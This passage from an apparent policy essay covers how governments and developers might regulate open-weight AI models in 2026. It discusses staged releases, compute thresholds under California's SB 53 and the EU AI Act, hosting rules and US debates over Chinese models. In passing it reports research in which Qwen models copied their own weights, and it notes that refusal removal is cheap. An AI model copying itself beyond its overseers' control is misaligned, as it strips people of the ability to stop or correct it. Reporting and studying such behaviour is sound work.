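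Practice had changed a little by 2026, when Z.ai and Moonshot each briefly held back the weights of a new model. But Moonshot had promised the download date in advance, so it may have delayed more to sell access than for safety. A staged release works as a safeguard only if the developer is willing to cancel the release of the weights.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical compromises. A developer could publish most of a model but keep a few layers on a server, so that nobody could run the full model without the developer. This would preserve a custody tether, but the constant communication with the server slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct small missing parts. Another method encrypts the model so that it works only on inputs the developer has processed, but this is currently practical only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than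 the leading open models have.

Blocking a release is a much bigger step. The founder of the Drupal web software, writing on dri.es, would allow a block only if the release made catastrophic harm much easier and the block would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition is hard for one country to meet. If the United States had blocked Ergo, people could still have downloaded K3.1 Pro, which scores higher on the index that Raschka uses. A block makes more sense when a model is clearly better than anything already public, or when several governments act together.

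### What the law asks of open-weight developers

California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Making a model available for others to copy or modify counts as deploying it, so publishing weights triggers the same duties as selling access. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws aimed at large developers. These laws require developers to explain how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents, but still allow them to publish weights. The reporting duty is also less effective for open models, because developers may not learn of incidents involving copies that other people run.

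The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Gomes explains that it presumes a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork, but not if their model is in this category. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Act's voluntary code of practice advises both open and closed developers to adopt safety measures before release. The code puts more weight on safeguards and documentation for open models because they are so hard to monitor afterwards.

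Whether these thresholds cover a particular model depends on its size and on how much text its developer trained it on. A common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where the active parameters are those the model uses for each token. This gives the amount of text at which some recent open models would cross each threshold:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10^25 (EU) | Tokens to reach 10^26 (California) |
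|---|---|---|---|
| Beam (Reflection AI) | 23 billion | 72 trillion | 725 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 617 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-Max (Alibaba) | 95 billion | 18 trillion | 175 trillion |

Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025. If Qwen3.8-Max was trained on the same amount, its training compute would be well over the European threshold but far below California's. Reinforcement learning adds compute and could push the model over California's threshold, but California's law may well miss some of the best open models. Neither threshold is likely to cover a model small enough to run at home.

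Gomes identifies another gap in the European rules. Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant, and the guidelines judge significance largely by how much computing power the modification used. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computing power, so the most dangerous change a user can make falls below the threshold.

### Hosting companies and the people who run open models

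Many users of the largest open models rent a server or pay someone else to run the model. A rule for hosting companies would therefore cover many deployments of the most capable open models, including some by people who would never register voluntarily.

The Trump administration considered such a rule in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), a draft executive order would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped it. The order would have given an identifiable party, the host, a strong reason to check customers, but it would not have covered open models from other countries.

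People also find open models in only a few places. Gillin reports that Nvidia bought Hugging Face for nearly $13 billion in 2026 and that the payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter, which connects developers to hundreds of models. American regulators can reach both buyers. A repository can remove a dangerous model or ask who is downloading it, but other sites can carry copies, so these measures work better against casual users than determined ones.

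The legal tether is fairly easy to extend to businesses that use open models. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, a company that sells software is liable for defects even if it wasn't at fault. Gomes points out that this includes companies that build an open model into a product or substantially modify one. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who publishes a model with its refusals removed is not liable under it.

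The founder of Drupal would divide the duties similarly. Developers would test their models, distributors would check where files came from, companies building products would limit what agents can do, and users would answer for deliberate misuse. This division makes sense for accidents and negligence, but it does little about an anonymous person with a graphics card, for whom the third premise remains true.

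### Why Washington did not ban Chinese open models

American officials have repeatedly considered going further. Axios reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, which would have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. The department also circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers, and security officials considered an advisory against Chinese models. The same group of officials blocked all three efforts.

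Kimi K3 revived the idea of banning open models in July 2026. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. An anonymous source told Axios that laboratories or their allies proposed a ban every three to five months. Dario Amodei denied that Anthropic supported a ban. Closed developers would gain from one, as Lawfare observes, but this doesn't make their safety concerns wrong.

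The administration settled on a distinction between open models and theft. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) describes officials defending open weights while threatening sanctions against companies that secretly copy American models on a large scale. In August the White House adopted a voluntary framework for testing closed models before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the framework says it does not restrict open models after their release. A Brookings researcher told Axios that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition.

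A ban on Chinese models also had practical problems. American companies relied on these cheap models, and even a government website used one from Alibaba. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* adds that a ban would be nearly impossible to enforce once people can download the weights. It would mostly have stopped law-abiding American companies from using the models, and those are the companies whose agents can most easily be traced to someone responsible.

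Congress and the administration have since turned to narrower measures. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes an October bill that would stop federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software built on them, and a similar provision for the Defense Department in the Senate's annual defence bill. In November, Reuters reported in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* that officials were considering making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, with the aim of discouraging such use without angering industry or Beijing.

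These measures are more about China than about controlling agents. An agent running on an American open model is just as hard to stop as one on a Chinese model, yet none of the proposals would affect it. Disclosure comes closest to a tether because it at least records which company is running which model.

### What openness is good for

Any rule that limits open releases has to be weighed against the benefits of those releases. Researchers can study an open model's inner workings without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues mention the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek-R1. Palisade could watch Qwen models copy their own weights only because Alibaba had published those weights.

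Open models also benefit people who never use them, because they keep prices down and give customers an alternative to closed models. Without them, a few American companies could charge more and set whatever conditions they liked.

The benefit is greatest for those who can't count on a foreign supplier. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. A government elsewhere can't train a frontier model, but it can download a smaller one and adapt it. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models showed that even an ally can lose access at short notice. China's government values the same independence, and the Jamestown Foundation notes that Chinese officials, banks and armed forces can run open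 models offline on classified data.

Tethering closed models leaves all of this intact. So do rules for commercial hosts, as long as small companies can afford to comply. A delay of a few weeks before release also does little harm, since most researchers and governments can wait. Letting a regulator withhold a model indefinitely does a lot of harm, and for most open models in 2026 the evidence of danger doesn't seem strong enough to justify it. Hacking ability comes closest to justifying it, because open models can now write exploits that they couldn't write a few months ago.

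### Whether developers will keep publishing their best models

In the spring of 2026, it looked as if developers might stop releasing open models. Alibaba kept Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni closed, and Z.ai did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the developers' need to make money. In *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI*, Chang saw Meta moving in the same direction.

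By August the trend had reversed. Moonshot had published Kimi K3, and Alibaba had said it would publish Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* reports that Meta released the open Muse Glimmer and planned to publish its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2. Reflection AI's Beam followed in October, K3.1 Pro in November and Ergo in December. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still keep their best models closed.

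The American releases are uneven. On Amazon's private software tasks, Ergo scored 65.4% and K3.1 Pro 58.6%, but Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 28.1% and Beam 26.4%. Amazon chose those tasks, and K3.1 Pro does better than Ergo on most of the public tests in the same comparison, so the best open model is still Chinese for now.

Beijing could change that by restricting foreign access to Chinese models. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) summarises reports that the Ministry of Commerce had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about doing so. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the options ranged from registering basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China, and officials had decided nothing by July. Webster (2026) points out that people have predicted a Chinese crackdown since January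 2025, yet the releases kept coming, and that Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open source in July. But those earlier predictions came before China had open models that could build exploits, so their failure is only modestly reassuring.

American companies would still have reasons to publish open models. Amazon rents out servers and Nvidia sells chips, so both can profit when people run a free model. That motive is more durable than a start-up's hope of attracting attention, and it doesn't depend on Beijing. If China did stop publishing, open models would probably keep improving from a lower level, trailing closed models by closer to six months than three. Users of closed models would then lose more by switching, so governments could ask somewhat more of them before they left.
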